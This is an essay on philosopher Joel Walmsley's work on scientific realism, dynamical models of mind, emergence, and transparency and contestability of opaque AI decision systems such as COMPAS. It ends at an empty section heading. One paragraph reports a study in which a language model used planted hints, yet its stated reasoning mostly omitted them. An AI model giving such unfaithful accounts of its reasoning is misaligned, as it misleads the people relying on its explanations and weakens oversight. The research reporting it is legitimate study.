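# Joel Walmsley: philosopher of mind, cognitive science and artificial intelligence at University College Cork

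## Education in Oxford and Toronto, and the post in Cork

Joel Walmsley is a philosopher of mind and of science who has taught at University College Cork (UCC), in the south of Ireland, since 2006. Readers interested in artificial intelligence are most likely to know him from "Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency", a 2021 article in the journal *AI & Society*, or from his 2012 book *Mind and Machine*. According to his UCC staff profile, he also works on theories of scientific explanation, emergence, the philosopher C.D. Broad, colour-blindness, and the "extended mind" hypothesis, which holds that a person's thinking can include parts of their body and surroundings.

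He read Psychology, Philosophy and Physiology at St Anne's College, Oxford, and took his BA in philosophy and psychology in 2000. He then moved to the University of Toronto for an MA (2001) and a PhD (2005) in philosophy, and became a junior fellow of Massey College there. He was interested in AI by 2000, when he gave a talk at Massey called "Machines, Thinking, and Thinking Machines: Towards a Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence", the earliest listed on an older staff page at University College Cork. In 2001 he spoke on emergence, and by 2004 he was speaking on what kind of explanation a dynamical model of the mind provides (a model whose equations describe continuous change over time). Most of his papers over the next decade were on these two subjects.

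He received the Clare Spurgin Scholarship at St Anne's in 1998, a scholarship from the Canadian Rhodes Scholars' Foundation in 2000, Massey's Catherall Travelling Scholarship in 2003, and in 2004 both an Ontario Graduate Scholarship and the Toronto philosophy department's George Paxton Young Memorial Scholarship. He stayed in Toronto as a postdoctoral fellow from June 2005 to June 2006 and started as a lecturer in Cork that September. The older staff page lists the lectureship as ending in December 2010, but his current profile lists him as still in the department, available to supervise doctorates and active in research in 2026.

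His grants have been small, as is common in philosophy. In 2008 he was on a team that won funding for a summer school in theory and philosophy, and he received €2,150 from a Cambridge project on the study of the mind for the first half of 2017. This is presumably the funding he mentions on his *Research* page, where he thanks the philosopher Tim Crane's New Directions in the Study of the Mind project for supporting his historical work on Broad. In 2013 he was nominated for the Fernando Gil International Prize in Philosophy of Science.

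### Some ideas behind the work

Most of Walmsley's writing starts from cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, computer science, neuroscience, linguistics and philosophy. Much of the field treats thinking as a kind of information processing, so a computer program can serve as a theory of how people remember, plan or recognise a face. AI then has a scientific use as well as a practical one, because researchers can test an account of how minds do a task by building a system that does it.

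Functionalism is the view that fits this practice best. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this account, pain is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. This description doesn't mention neurons. If functionalists are right, a machine whose internal states had the right causal relations to its inputs, its outputs and each other would have a mind, even if it were made of silicon. Critics reply that a system might have all the right relations and still feel nothing.

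A separate question is how the mind relates to the brain, or more generally how any whole relates to its parts. To reduce a property of a whole is to show that it consists entirely of facts about the parts, as physicists did when they explained the temperature of a gas as the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Emergence is the claim that some wholes have properties that nobody could deduce from their parts or reduce to them. Accounts of emergence differ on whether the failure is one of deduction or reduction, and on whether it lies in nature or only in what people know.

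Philosophers have rival theories of explanation. On the covering-law account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. For example, a burst pipe is explained by the law that water expands when it freezes, together with the facts that the pipe was full and sealed and that the temperature fell well below zero overnight. Someone who had known all this the evening before could have predicted the burst, and on this account explanation and prediction have the same logical form. John Roberts, in a chapter of Hitchcock's *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Science* (2004), calls the picture of science behind this account influential but overly simple. He points to other accounts on which a good explanation need not cite any law. It may instead trace the causal processes that led to the event, or show how one pattern of argument unifies many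 different phenomena. Walmsley's 2008 paper on dynamical models belongs to this dispute, and Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, cites it among the sources of a "received view" that he sets out to challenge.

Machine learning is relevant mainly to Walmsley's later work. With it, programmers let a system find patterns in data instead of writing its rules by hand, as they once did. A bank might train a system on thousands of past loans, producing a large set of numbers that turns an application into a score. Nobody chose those numbers individually, and often nobody can explain in ordinary terms why a given applicant scored badly.

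### The work with André Kukla

At Toronto, Walmsley wrote three works with André Kukla, a professor in both the psychology and philosophy departments who had already published books on scientific realism and social constructivism. "Mysticism and Social Epistemology", in the journal *Episteme*, treats mysticism as a topic in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from and with one another. Kukla was writing a book on ineffable knowledge at about that time. Hackett published their textbook on theories of mind, *Mind: A Historical and Philosophical Introduction to the Major Theories*, in 2006, the year Walmsley moved to Cork.

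The third is a chapter in the volume that Hitchcock edited, published while Walmsley was still a doctoral student. Hitchcock put eight yes-or-no questions to pairs of philosophers who took opposite sides, and had each pair agree on the exact wording first. This pair debated whether a theory's predictive success can warrant belief in the unobservable entities it postulates, such as viruses, radio waves and quarks. Jarrett Leplin, of the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, answered yes, and Kukla and Walmsley answered no.

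Both sides had in mind an argument that Hilary Putnam made famous. According to this argument, science predicts far better than chance, and this success would be a miracle unless its theories were at least roughly true and the things they describe were real. People should therefore be scientific realists and believe that those things exist.

Leplin thinks ordinary predictive success is too easy to achieve to support this conclusion, so he rests his case on *novel* success. A result is novel for a theory if it is independent and unique. Independence requires that the result not be an instance of any general law that was essential to constructing the theory, since otherwise the theory would have yielded it whether true or false. Uniqueness requires that no viable rival offer another basis for predicting the same result. One of his examples is Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which implies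 that a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a circular disk. The spot does appear, although nobody had built it into the theory and no particle theory of light could predict it. Leplin argues that the only good explanation for a sustained record of such successes is that the theory has correctly identified the mechanism at work.

The standard objection to realism is historical. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, and physicists believed that an ether carried light, but neither exists. Leplin answers that we should trust only the posits responsible for a theory's success. James Clerk Maxwell may have found electromagnetic waves inconceivable without an ether, but his equations give the right predictions without it, so their success was never evidence for the ether. Leplin repeated much of this case in *Enlisting Popper in the Case for Scientific Realism*, where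 he credits Karl Popper, ahead of Putnam, with the idea that leaving a theory's success unexplained means accepting miracles.

Kukla and Walmsley argued only that success is not a good ground for realism, and allowed that there may be other good grounds. They attacked a weak version of the doctrine, on which it is merely *possible*, given the laws of physics, to reach a position that justifies belief in a theory. If success cannot support this version, it cannot support any stronger one. It was sensible to specify which version they meant. Norton (2026), in *The Proliferation of Scientific Realisms*, complains that philosophers have since multiplied formulations of realism into "expanding disarray".

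They first argue that realism has a competitor. They agree with Leplin that one popular candidate fails. Bas van Fraassen had suggested that successful theories need no special explanation, because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones. Leplin replied that tough qualifying rounds explain why Wimbledon finalists in general play well, but not what makes Pete Sampras good. Similarly, selection explains why scientists have successful theories, but not what makes quantum mechanics successful.

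The better candidate is surrealism, the view that the world behaves *as if* the theories were true. Leplin had argued that it faces a dilemma. If the surrealist means that a successful theory makes the same observable predictions as some true theory, then a successful theory with no rival that makes the same predictions must itself be true, and the surrealist has become a realist. If the surrealist means only that the theory's observable predictions are correct, the view just repeats the fact it is meant to explain.

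Kukla and Walmsley answer that the second option conflates two different views. The first, which they call weak surrealism, holds that it is a law of nature that the observable world behaves as if theory T were true. The second, which they call fragmentalism, accepts a collection of observed regularities and considers it an accident that they match what T implies. Suppose a physicist derives from T a consequence nobody had considered. The weak surrealist will expect to observe it, but the fragmentalist has no reason to and may even begin to doubt the match. Weak surrealism therefore goes beyond the known successes, without any commitment to quarks.

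A realist will find this unsatisfying. What could keep all those observable consequences in line, if not the very mechanisms T describes? Kukla and Walmsley reply that what counts as intelligible has changed over time (physicists have by turns accepted and rejected action at a distance), and that it may mark nothing more than the point where people are content to stop asking. They then set the realist a task: find a feature of explanations that truth has more of than mere observational accuracy, and that is also a reason to believe. Probability is plainly a reason to believe, but it favours the wrong side. If T is true, all its observable consequences are true, while the reverse does not hold, so

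P(T is true) ≤ P(all of T's observable consequences are true).

In the chapter, Kukla and Walmsley judge Larry Laudan's historical argument against realism inconclusive. Laudan had argued from discarded theories that success is no sign of truth, but a realist can raise the standard of success until the old theories no longer meet it. Their main objection to Putnam's argument for realism, which they take from Laudan and Arthur Fine, is that it is circular. Putnam infers that an explanation is true because it is the best one, but realists and anti-realists disagree about exactly this step when the explanation involves unobservable things. Richard Boyd had defended the step by pointing out that everyone, including anti-realists, infers to the best explanation in everyday matters. Kukla and Walmsley reply that an anti-realist can accept such inferences only when they concern observable things.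 They concede that this restriction looks arbitrary but deny that arbitrariness is a decisive fault.

This is probably the weakest point in the chapter. Leplin argues earlier in the same book that scientists can trust an observation only if they have reason to think conditions were right for it, and that unobservable processes can interfere with those conditions. If so, an anti-realist who gives up all theory about the unobservable also loses some of the grounds for believing the observations, and the restricted rule is worse than arbitrary. Kukla and Walmsley do not address this argument. They do not discuss novelty either, although their weak surrealist does expect unfamiliar consequences to come true. The weak surrealist has no account of why they should. Leplin counts this as a failure to explain, while Kukla and Walmsley see only an unsatisfied preference for mechanisms.

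Park raises a further objection to surrealism in *Surrealism Is Not an Alternative to Scientific Realism*, noting that a theory can succeed when only some of its observable consequences are true, as Ptolemy's astronomy and the theory that bad air causes disease did. Full observational accuracy cannot explain their success, since neither theory had it. Kukla and Walmsley had partly allowed for this by letting "accurate" include "approximately accurate". That helps with Ptolemy, whose tables were good for their time, but they do not say how close an approximation must be. Laudan had made the same complaint about the realists' "approximate truth".

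## How minds are explained: dynamical models, emergence and the book Mind and Machine

In 2008 Walmsley published an article in the journal *Minds and Machines* on explanation in dynamical cognitive science. He argued that its practitioners both seek and provide covering-law explanations. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), William Bechtel had already claimed this of some dynamical models. Walmsley made the claim about the approach in general, and supported it with two of the most successful dynamical models and the stated aims of the approach's advocates.

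The first model is about wagging fingers. A person holds out both index fingers and moves them rhythmically, either in-phase (both pointing inward together, then outward together) or anti-phase (in parallel, like windscreen wipers). At low speed people can keep up either pattern. If they start in anti-phase and speed up, there comes a point where their fingers switch to in-phase without their intending it. Slowing down again does not bring the old pattern back, and people who start in-phase never switch. Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A theoretical model of phase transitions in human hand movements*, captured all this in one equation:

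dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is the relative phase, meaning how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 for in-phase movement and π radians (180 degrees) for anti-phase. The left-hand side, dφ/dt, is the rate at which φ changes. The parameters a and b, which are never negative, set the strength of the two terms, and their ratio k = b/a gets smaller as the fingers move faster. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, simplify the equation by measuring time in units of 1/a, which leaves k as the only parameter:

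dφ/dt = −sin φ − 2k sin 2φ

Both sines are zero at φ = 0 and at φ = π, so either pattern would last for ever if nothing disturbed it. But fingers always wobble a little. Suppose they are in anti-phase and slip by a small amount δ, so that φ = π + δ. Then sin φ is roughly −δ and sin 2φ is roughly 2δ, which gives

dδ/dt ≈ (1 − 4k) δ

If 1 − 4k is negative the slip dies away, and if it is positive the slip grows.

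| k | Speed of movement | 1 − 4k | A slip of 0.100 radians, one time unit later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | slow | −2.0 | 0.014 |
| 0.30 | just below the switch | −0.2 | 0.082 |
| 0.25 | critical | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | fast | +0.6 | 0.182 |

Past the critical speed, therefore, the smallest slip carries the fingers away from anti-phase. The corresponding figure for in-phase movement is −(1 + 4k), which is negative at every speed, so nobody switches the other way. The second row of the table also gives a prediction that people should take much longer to recover from a disturbance just before the switch. Fuchs and Kelso give such predictions more weight than the switch itself, because the modellers set out to reproduce the switch.

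According to Walmsley, we explain why someone's fingers switched by deducing the switch from the equation, which serves as the law, together with the starting phase and the speed the person reached.

### Laws without mechanisms

The equation has no terms for nerves or muscles, and many philosophers of neuroscience think this disqualifies it as an explanation. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribes it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism responsible. One of their test cases is the finger model, whose variables are features of the movement that can be observed from outside. A critic can therefore say that the model describes how fingers move without explaining why.

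Walmsley is among those who reply that the equation also covers cases no one has observed, such as what would happen if an experimenter knocked one finger off its rhythm. Zednik does not think this is enough, because the equation holds only for things that behave like coupled oscillators, and nothing in it helps a researcher find out which things do, or when they will stop. A description of the underlying nerves and muscles would probably help with this.

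A better reply is that the equation applies widely. According to Fuchs and Kelso, versions of it also fit an arm moving with a leg, a limb keeping time with a metronome, and two people who watch each other move. These systems do not share the same wiring, so the wiring of any one of them cannot explain why they all behave alike. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, defends this style of explanation for a different model. She draws on Robert Batterman's idea of a minimal model, which explains a shared pattern by showing that the details in which the systems differ are irrelevant to it. By the same reasoning, the finger equation explains the general pattern, though it leaves open how human fingers in particular produce it.

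Raoul Gervais and Erik Weber raised a different objection. They approved of Walmsley's starting from scientific practice, but in *The Covering Law Model Applied to Dynamical Cognitive Science* (2011) they argued that he leaves out causation. In the standard illustration, one can use the angle of the sun to deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Walmsley had mentioned such cases only in his notes. Gervais and Weber added that dynamical researchers have no exceptionless laws from which to deduce anything. They still considered the explanations sound because they identify causes, in the sense of things one can change to make a difference. The finger experiment fits this account well because the pattern changes when the experimenter raises the speed. The account also lets defenders of dynamical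 models claim causal knowledge without claiming to know the mechanism.

Walmsley's second model causes him more trouble. It deals with a mistake that Jean Piaget discovered in infants. An experimenter hides a toy several times at place A and then, in full view, at place B, and the infant still reaches for A. Esther Thelen and her colleagues model the infant's planning as a field of activation, with a point for each place the infant might reach for, and they give the field three inputs:

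S = S(task) + S(specific) + S(memory)

The first is the unchanging layout, the second is the cue on the present trial, and the third is the trace of earlier reaches. Once activation at some point passes a threshold, the infant reaches there. Walmsley stressed that one can deduce predictions from this model, as one can from the finger equation. Zednik accepts this but points out that Thelen's team also broke reaching down into simpler processes and speculated about where in the brain to find them, which is how scientists describe a mechanism. The same mathematics can therefore express a law or describe a mechanism. Zednik seems right about this case. Walmsley's account fits the finger model but is too narrow for the dynamical approach as a whole. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer considers that approach too varied to fall under any single hypothesis.

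### Bodies, notebooks and the extended mind

A law can relate quantities whether they are inside or outside the skull. This is presumably why Walmsley thought the covering-law style of explanation might strengthen the link between dynamical models and "situated" cognition, a family of views that hold that the body and surroundings matter more than incidentally to thinking. In *Methodological situatedness; or, DEEDS worth doing and pursuing*, Walmsley (2008) separates two claims that supporters of situated cognition tend to treat as one. The metaphysical claim is that cognitive processes are sometimes partly made up of things outside the organism. The methodological claim is that researchers who want to explain cognition need to study the body and the environment as well as the brain.

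Walmsley's main scientific example is how infants learn to walk. Newborns make stepping movements when someone holds them upright, lose the ability at about two months, and regain it at eight to ten. Researchers traditionally explained this by the maturing of a control centre in the brain. But infants stop stepping largely because their legs get too heavy. Thelen and Linda Smith found that infants who no longer step when held upright still do so when they lie on their backs or have their legs in water, and that adding weights to the legs of infants who can step makes them stop.

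Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the philosophical example. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so a functionalist should count it as part of his mind.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think arguments like this rest on a fallacy, because a thing may interact closely with a mind without being part of it. Walmsley replies that the objection does not affect the methodological claim, since leg weight can help explain stepping even if nobody calls it part of the infant's mind. This is a sensible way to protect the research, but it gives up the claim that made the Otto example interesting, which is that a notebook can contain beliefs. Most critics could reject that claim and still accept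 that psychologists should take leg weight into account.

### Emergence, from dynamics to committees

Walmsley noticed that his account of dynamical models as covering-law explanations makes them hard to combine with emergence. A covering-law explanation requires a deduction that the classic theories of emergence rule out, so the same phenomenon cannot be both emergent and explained in this way. Many people in the field had assumed that dynamical models and emergence belong together, since both seem to involve order arising from many interacting parts.

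Walmsley offers two solutions in *Emergence and reduction in dynamical cognitive science* (2010). The first keeps emergence but makes it a relation between laws, which he calls "nomological emergence". One might be able to deduce a finger switch from the law of coordination but not deduce that law from the laws governing neurons. The second replaces emergence with Jaegwon Kim's functional reduction, which first defines a property by its causal role and then finds what fills that role in the brain. Walmsley left the choice open until the science had developed further. The finger model gives some support to reduction, since Fuchs and Kelso note that its equation can be derived from equations for two coupled oscillators. Those oscillators still represent limbs, though, and a derivation from the behaviour of neurons would be stronger support.

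In *Emergence, group judgment and the discursive dilemma* (2015), Walmsley defends an older account of emergence, which the Cambridge philosopher C.D. Broad set out in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Broad called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts taken separately or in other combinations. People could learn the law connecting the parts to the whole only by observing the whole. Walmsley argues that this account is coherent, involves no mystery, and applies to groups of people.

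His example is a puzzle about voting. Suppose a court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court could avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the premises and deriving the verdict from them, but it would then find the defendant liable although two of its three members disagree. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes how Christian List and Philip Pettit rest much of their case for the autonomy of groups on this dilemma. Walmsley uses it to support a "non-reductive individualism", on which a group consists only of its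 members but has judgments that do not reduce to theirs. He also concludes that emergence does not require the apparatus of complexity theory.

The verdict may not be emergent, since anyone who knows the three opinions and the voting procedure can easily work it out. A follower of Broad can answer that the procedure serves as the connecting law, because the judges' opinions about the contract do not reveal whether the court votes on premises or on conclusions. But courts get their procedures from people, and a reductionist will want to count facts about those people among the facts about individuals. Even if the verdict is emergent, it doesn't follow that the court thinks. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues that joint problem-solving, at least in the forms found so far, gives no reason to think a group has cognition of its own in any serious sense.

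Walmsley has also studied Broad (1887–1971) himself. Broad taught for many years at Trinity College and wrote that he had "nothing worth calling a system of philosophy of my own", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad*. He was strongest at explaining other people's theories and assessing them with great care. Historians usually place him among the "British emergentists". Walmsley seems to doubt the label, judging by the title of his 2015 conference talk, which University College Cork lists as "There's no such thing as British Emergentism, and it's a good thing too". He returned to the subject in a 2017 lecture at Cambridge and a 2019 article in Italian.

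In 2022 Walmsley edited *C. D. Broad: Key Unpublished Writings*, a 390-page volume with a foreword by Simon Blackburn. He wrote the general introduction and an introduction to each of the five parts. The volume contains autobiographical notes from 1954 to 1968, essays on Hegel, Hume, Bradley and Bacon, papers on causation and change, and two pieces on psychical research, one about poltergeists. The publisher credits Broad with anticipating later work on emergence, but none of the titles in the volume mentions it. Readers who want Broad's theory of emergence still need his 1925 book.

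### Mind and Machine

Walmsley brought much of this together in *Mind and Machine* (2012), a short book for students. He organised it around two questions: could a machine think, and are we such machines? The questions are separate because someone could believe that a silicon mind is possible but deny that human minds work that way.

Blaise Pascal built a calculator in 1642 to help with his father's work as a tax collector, and Leibniz later designed one that could also multiply and divide. Descartes had maintained that no machine could master a language. That claim is in doubt if learning a language consists of applying logical procedures, as Noam Chomsky's theory suggests, and if gears can carry out such procedures. Alan Turing described a programmable machine that could carry out any procedure made up of finitely many simple mechanical steps. This made the second question precise: can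 a mind do anything that a Turing machine cannot?

Walmsley goes through the main reasons for thinking so, including arguments from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and John Searle's Chinese Room. Some philosophers take the theorem to show that mathematicians can recognise truths no machine could prove. In the Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Two chapters on neural networks follow, and then one on dynamical and embodied models. The last chapter is about cyborgs, hybrids and human nature. The publisher also lists the Singularity, the supposed point at which self-improving machines surpass human intelligence, among the book's topics.

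The first five chapters of *Mind and Machine* are mostly exposition, according to O'Madagain's (2014) review of the same title. In the sixth, Walmsley argues that dynamical models are an indispensable supplement to the other kinds of model. A program fixes the order of its steps but not how long each one takes, and on this view the same is true of a neural network. A dynamical model includes time as a variable. Randall Beer's simulated insects show why this might matter. The best walkers combined an internal rhythm with feedback from their legs, so they could adjust to the ground when the feedback was available and keep walking when it was not.

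Walmsley gives three reasons for studying the mind by building up from simple skills such as an insect's walk. First, evolution took far longer to produce creatures that react deftly to a changing world than it then took to produce speech or chess, which suggests that such reactions were harder to achieve and that the other abilities may follow quickly once they are in place. Second, if so, people may have been wrong to regard chess as the great achievement of cognition, and coping with a changing environment may be what cognitive scientists most need to explain. Third, researchers have used dynamical models beyond low-level skills, for decision-making and for sorting things into perceptual categories. The first reason is the boldest and the least secure, since the time evolution took to produce a skill is only a rough guide to how hard an engineer will find it.

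O'Madagain's main objection is to the claim that cognitive processes are *essentially* temporal. Some philosophers once identified pain with the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, and functionalists accused them of meat-chauvinism, because a creature without C-fibres might still feel pain. O'Madagain thinks that treating timing as part of the nature of a thought invites a parallel charge of "time-chauvinism", because plants might carry out cognitive processes like ours but vastly more slowly. Representing the unchanging fact that 1 + 1 = 2 might also take no time, or might happen in a system that is not dynamical.

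Walmsley already gives a functionalist answer in the book. He writes that if the equations for cognition and for the brain turned out to have the same form, we could say that cognition had been functionally reduced to the brain, and still allow that a system made of something else could have the same dynamics. O'Madagain replies that the mind would still depend on time, even if it didn't depend on biological tissue.

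For slow thinkers, at least, Walmsley's answer works better than O'Madagain allows. Take two systems that obey the finger equation, one with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the other with a = 0.001 and b = 0.0005. The second takes a thousand times longer to settle, but k is 0.5 in both, and once each has its own unit of time the equations are identical. If form is what counts, a plant could share a cognitive process with a person. (The surroundings would have to slow down too. A walker that corrected its balance a thousand times more slowly would fall over.)

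Arithmetic is a harder case for him. A machine that adds in discrete steps gets 2 however long it pauses between steps, so timing does not seem to be part of what makes this thought what it is. The timeless thinker is a weaker example, because it is hard to see what causes and effects a functionalist could identify in a being for which nothing ever happens. On balance, the objection succeeds against the claim that all cognition is essentially dynamical, but not against the more modest claim that skills like walking cannot be understood without dynamical models. O'Madagain called the book "challenging and illuminating". In 2020, he and Walmsley published a paper on how people judge one another's motives.

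The language models of 2025 and 2026 are another challenge to the case for starting with simple skills. They can converse, write software and prove theorems, and their developers trained them on text without first building anything that could walk. This fits Walmsley's suggestion that language and chess were never the hardest part, although a defender of starting with simple skills can answer that the models learned from the writings of people who already had them. Timing also matters little to the models, since the same model can produce the same answer on a slower computer, only later. Someone who denies that the models think at all can still hold that real thought has to grow out of skills like walking, but will have to say what the models lack, which returns the argument to the first of the book's two questions.

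## Opaque AI systems: transparency, the right to challenge, and epistemic injustice

Banks, employers and courts use machines to help make decisions about people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley (2020) argues that when nobody can explain such a decision, these institutions owe people at least the ability to challenge it. He calls this conclusion tentative.

Opacity is a fairly new problem for AI, since anyone with the code of an older, hand-written system could in principle trace how it reached an answer. With machine learning, even the developers can soon lose track of how a system works. People still trust such systems. Jennifer Logg and her colleagues asked volunteers to judge things such as how popular a song would be or how likely two people were to be attracted to each other. The volunteers followed advice more closely when they thought it came from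 an algorithm than from a person. Walmsley worries about this when the advice concerns loans, job interviews or parole, though he isn't much troubled by it when the advice is about films or restaurants.

### Outward and functional transparency

People who call for transparency often want different things. Walmsley uses the term "outward transparency" for openness about a system's purpose, its abilities and the fact that it is a machine. A company that is open about purpose says why it built the system and what values and commercial interests shaped it. Openness about abilities rules out hype, such as *New Scientist*'s 2019 claim that new simulations could model "every conceivable social interaction". The airline Aer Lingus was not open enough about using a machine when a bot handled customers' first messages on Twitter and said it was a bot only if they asked. Walmsley thinks honesty is enough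 to achieve all of this. That is nearly right, but developers can be honest only about the limits they have found, and finding them takes testing.

Functional transparency is harder. It means being able to explain a system's inner workings, either in general (type) or for one decision (token). Suppose a parole board uses the invented score below and treats 40 points or more as high risk.

| Question | Rule | One prisoner's answer | Points |
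|---|---|---|---|
| Previous convictions | 10 points each | 1 | 10 |
| Moves of home in the year before arrest | 5 points each | 3 | 15 |
| Unemployed at arrest | 20 points if yes | Yes | 20 |
| Total | | | 45 |

The rules alone give type transparency. Together with the prisoner's answers, they also give token transparency, because anyone can deduce that he scored 45 points and would have scored 25 with a job. This deduction has the same form as a covering-law explanation, with the rules as the laws and the answers as the starting conditions.

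Walmsley points out that one can partly explain a score without knowing the rules behind it. If the rules were secret but the prisoner's lawyer could resubmit the form with "employed" in place of "unemployed", the 20-point drop would partly explain this prisoner's score. With a machine-learning system, the lawyer could not assume that the same change would lower another prisoner's score by 20 points, because the effect of one answer may depend on all the others. Conversely, one can assess the rules without looking at any particular case, for instance by asking whether a score should take account of someone's postcode or education at all.

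### The COMPAS score

His main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that uses 137 questions to estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend. Judges and officials in several US states have used its scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 Julia Angwin and her colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from one Florida county with whether the people scored went on to reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did, it had labelled 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

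Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested the accuracy of COMPAS in 2018. They gave short descriptions of defendants to people with no training in criminal justice, whose pooled predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

Walmsley also objects on procedural grounds that the company that owns COMPAS treats the calculation as a trade secret, and that some courts have not let defendants cross-examine the system as they could a human witness.

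These facts make COMPAS an awkward example for him. The obstacle he describes is commercial secrecy, which a legislature could remove, and he gives no evidence that the calculation itself is too complex to explain. If a formula with two inputs predicts as well, courts could use that instead. He mentions banning opaque systems where the stakes are high, but never explains why a right to challenge them would be better.

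He also claims that nobody can judge the balance between fairness and accuracy without knowing how a system works. But ProPublica measured the disparity from outside, and he himself says that general bias is easier to detect than a single biased decision because it shows up in statistics. Part of the trade-off is arithmetic. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. A score flags 70% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 70% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly, which is 30% of those who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 200 people, 60 of them wrongly, which is 7.5%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first. Someone has to decide which kind of equality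 matters more, and knowing how the system works will not settle that.

### Challenging a decision without an explanation

Walmsley thinks that for many machine-learning systems, people can offer at best what the philosopher Carl Hempel called an explanation sketch, a vague indication of the relevant laws and conditions that still needs filling out. People accept such sketches from one another every day, so demanding more from machines may be a double standard. Full openness can also do harm, because applicants who learn that a CV scanner favours certain universities can add "Oxford" in invisible white text. Walmsley also takes from Scott Robbins the argument that if employers already knew which considerations mattered, they would not need machine learning to find them. This argument is weaker than it looks, since a system could discover an unexpected pattern and its developers could still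 inspect the pattern before using it.

Language models can give reasons for their answers in fluent prose, but those may not be the reasons that produced the answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted hints to the answers in test questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A rejected applicant who relied on reasons like these might challenge one that had no bearing on the decision.

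Walmsley's alternative is contestability, the possibility of challenging an output whether or not anyone can explain it. He is right that challenging an output is separable from explaining it. If a machine marks a correct exam answer as wrong, the student can prove the error with just the textbook. But a prisoner whom a system rates as likely to reoffend cannot prove that he won't. He can challenge how the system reached its prediction, but he needs to know something about how it did so. Walmsley concedes that discrimination in a single case is hard to confirm, because someone can usually offer a plausible justification. The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms* describes a parole case in which neither the prisoner, Rodriguez, nor his lawyers, nor the parole board could see the variables they needed to challenge the result.

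Some people will not know they have grounds for complaint. A woman turned down by a biased hiring tool sees only her own refusal and cannot see the pattern across applicants. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* argues that the way organisations currently use AI can make injustice difficult or impossible to discover. Contestability without explanation therefore works best where people can check the right answer independently, and worst for predictions about individuals, the cases that most concern Walmsley.

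He suggests three ways to provide it. The simplest is human review, in which a judge treats the score as one piece of evidence and hears the defendant's side. Walmsley admits that this may be slow and may introduce reviewers' biases, but he values it because a human remains responsible for the decision. His own evidence raises a more serious difficulty. If people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, reviewers may approve whatever the system recommends.

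Developers could also ask users during design whether a system seems accurate and fair. This may catch confusing questions or obvious mistakes, but Walmsley acknowledges that it produces systems people *perceive* as fair. A focus group could be satisfied with a score like COMPAS, because the disparity appears only when someone compares thousands of outcomes.

The most ambitious proposal is to use challenges to train the system. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward, so developers could count each challenge as a penalty. Music streaming companies already do something similar when listeners reject a song. Walmsley recognises that the comparison is imperfect, because a listener and a streaming company both want better recommendations, while a defendant and the state want different things.

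But such a signal rewards outputs that nobody challenges, even if they are wrong. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 100 people from a rich district and 100 from a poor one, and 60 of the rich applicants and 10 of the poor ones complain successfully. The system then gets six times as many corrections for its mistakes about the rich, and improves mainly for people who know how to complain. The lender could also reduce complaints by approving everyone, since nobody complains about an undeserved loan.

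Walmsley partly anticipates this. He says it might be too much to let defendants rate their own scores, and suggests using other signals, such as how often parole boards overrule the system or whether borrowers repay loans it expected them to default on. These signals are better, but a parole board's decisions reflect its prejudices, and an applicant who is refused a loan cannot prove the system wrong by repaying it. A lender could reduce the problem by reviewing a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody disputed, and by lending to a few of the people it would normally reject.

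Gloria Andrada, Robert Clowes and Paul Smart cite the article in *Varieties of Transparency*. They group Walmsley's kinds of transparency under "reflective transparency", the ability to see *into* a system, but say they lack space for a detailed comparison. They contrast this with "transparency-in-use", in which a tool works so smoothly that its user stops noticing it. Transparency-in-use poses a risk to human review that Walmsley does not discuss, because a judge who has stopped noticing the score is unlikely to question it.

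### The law since 2020

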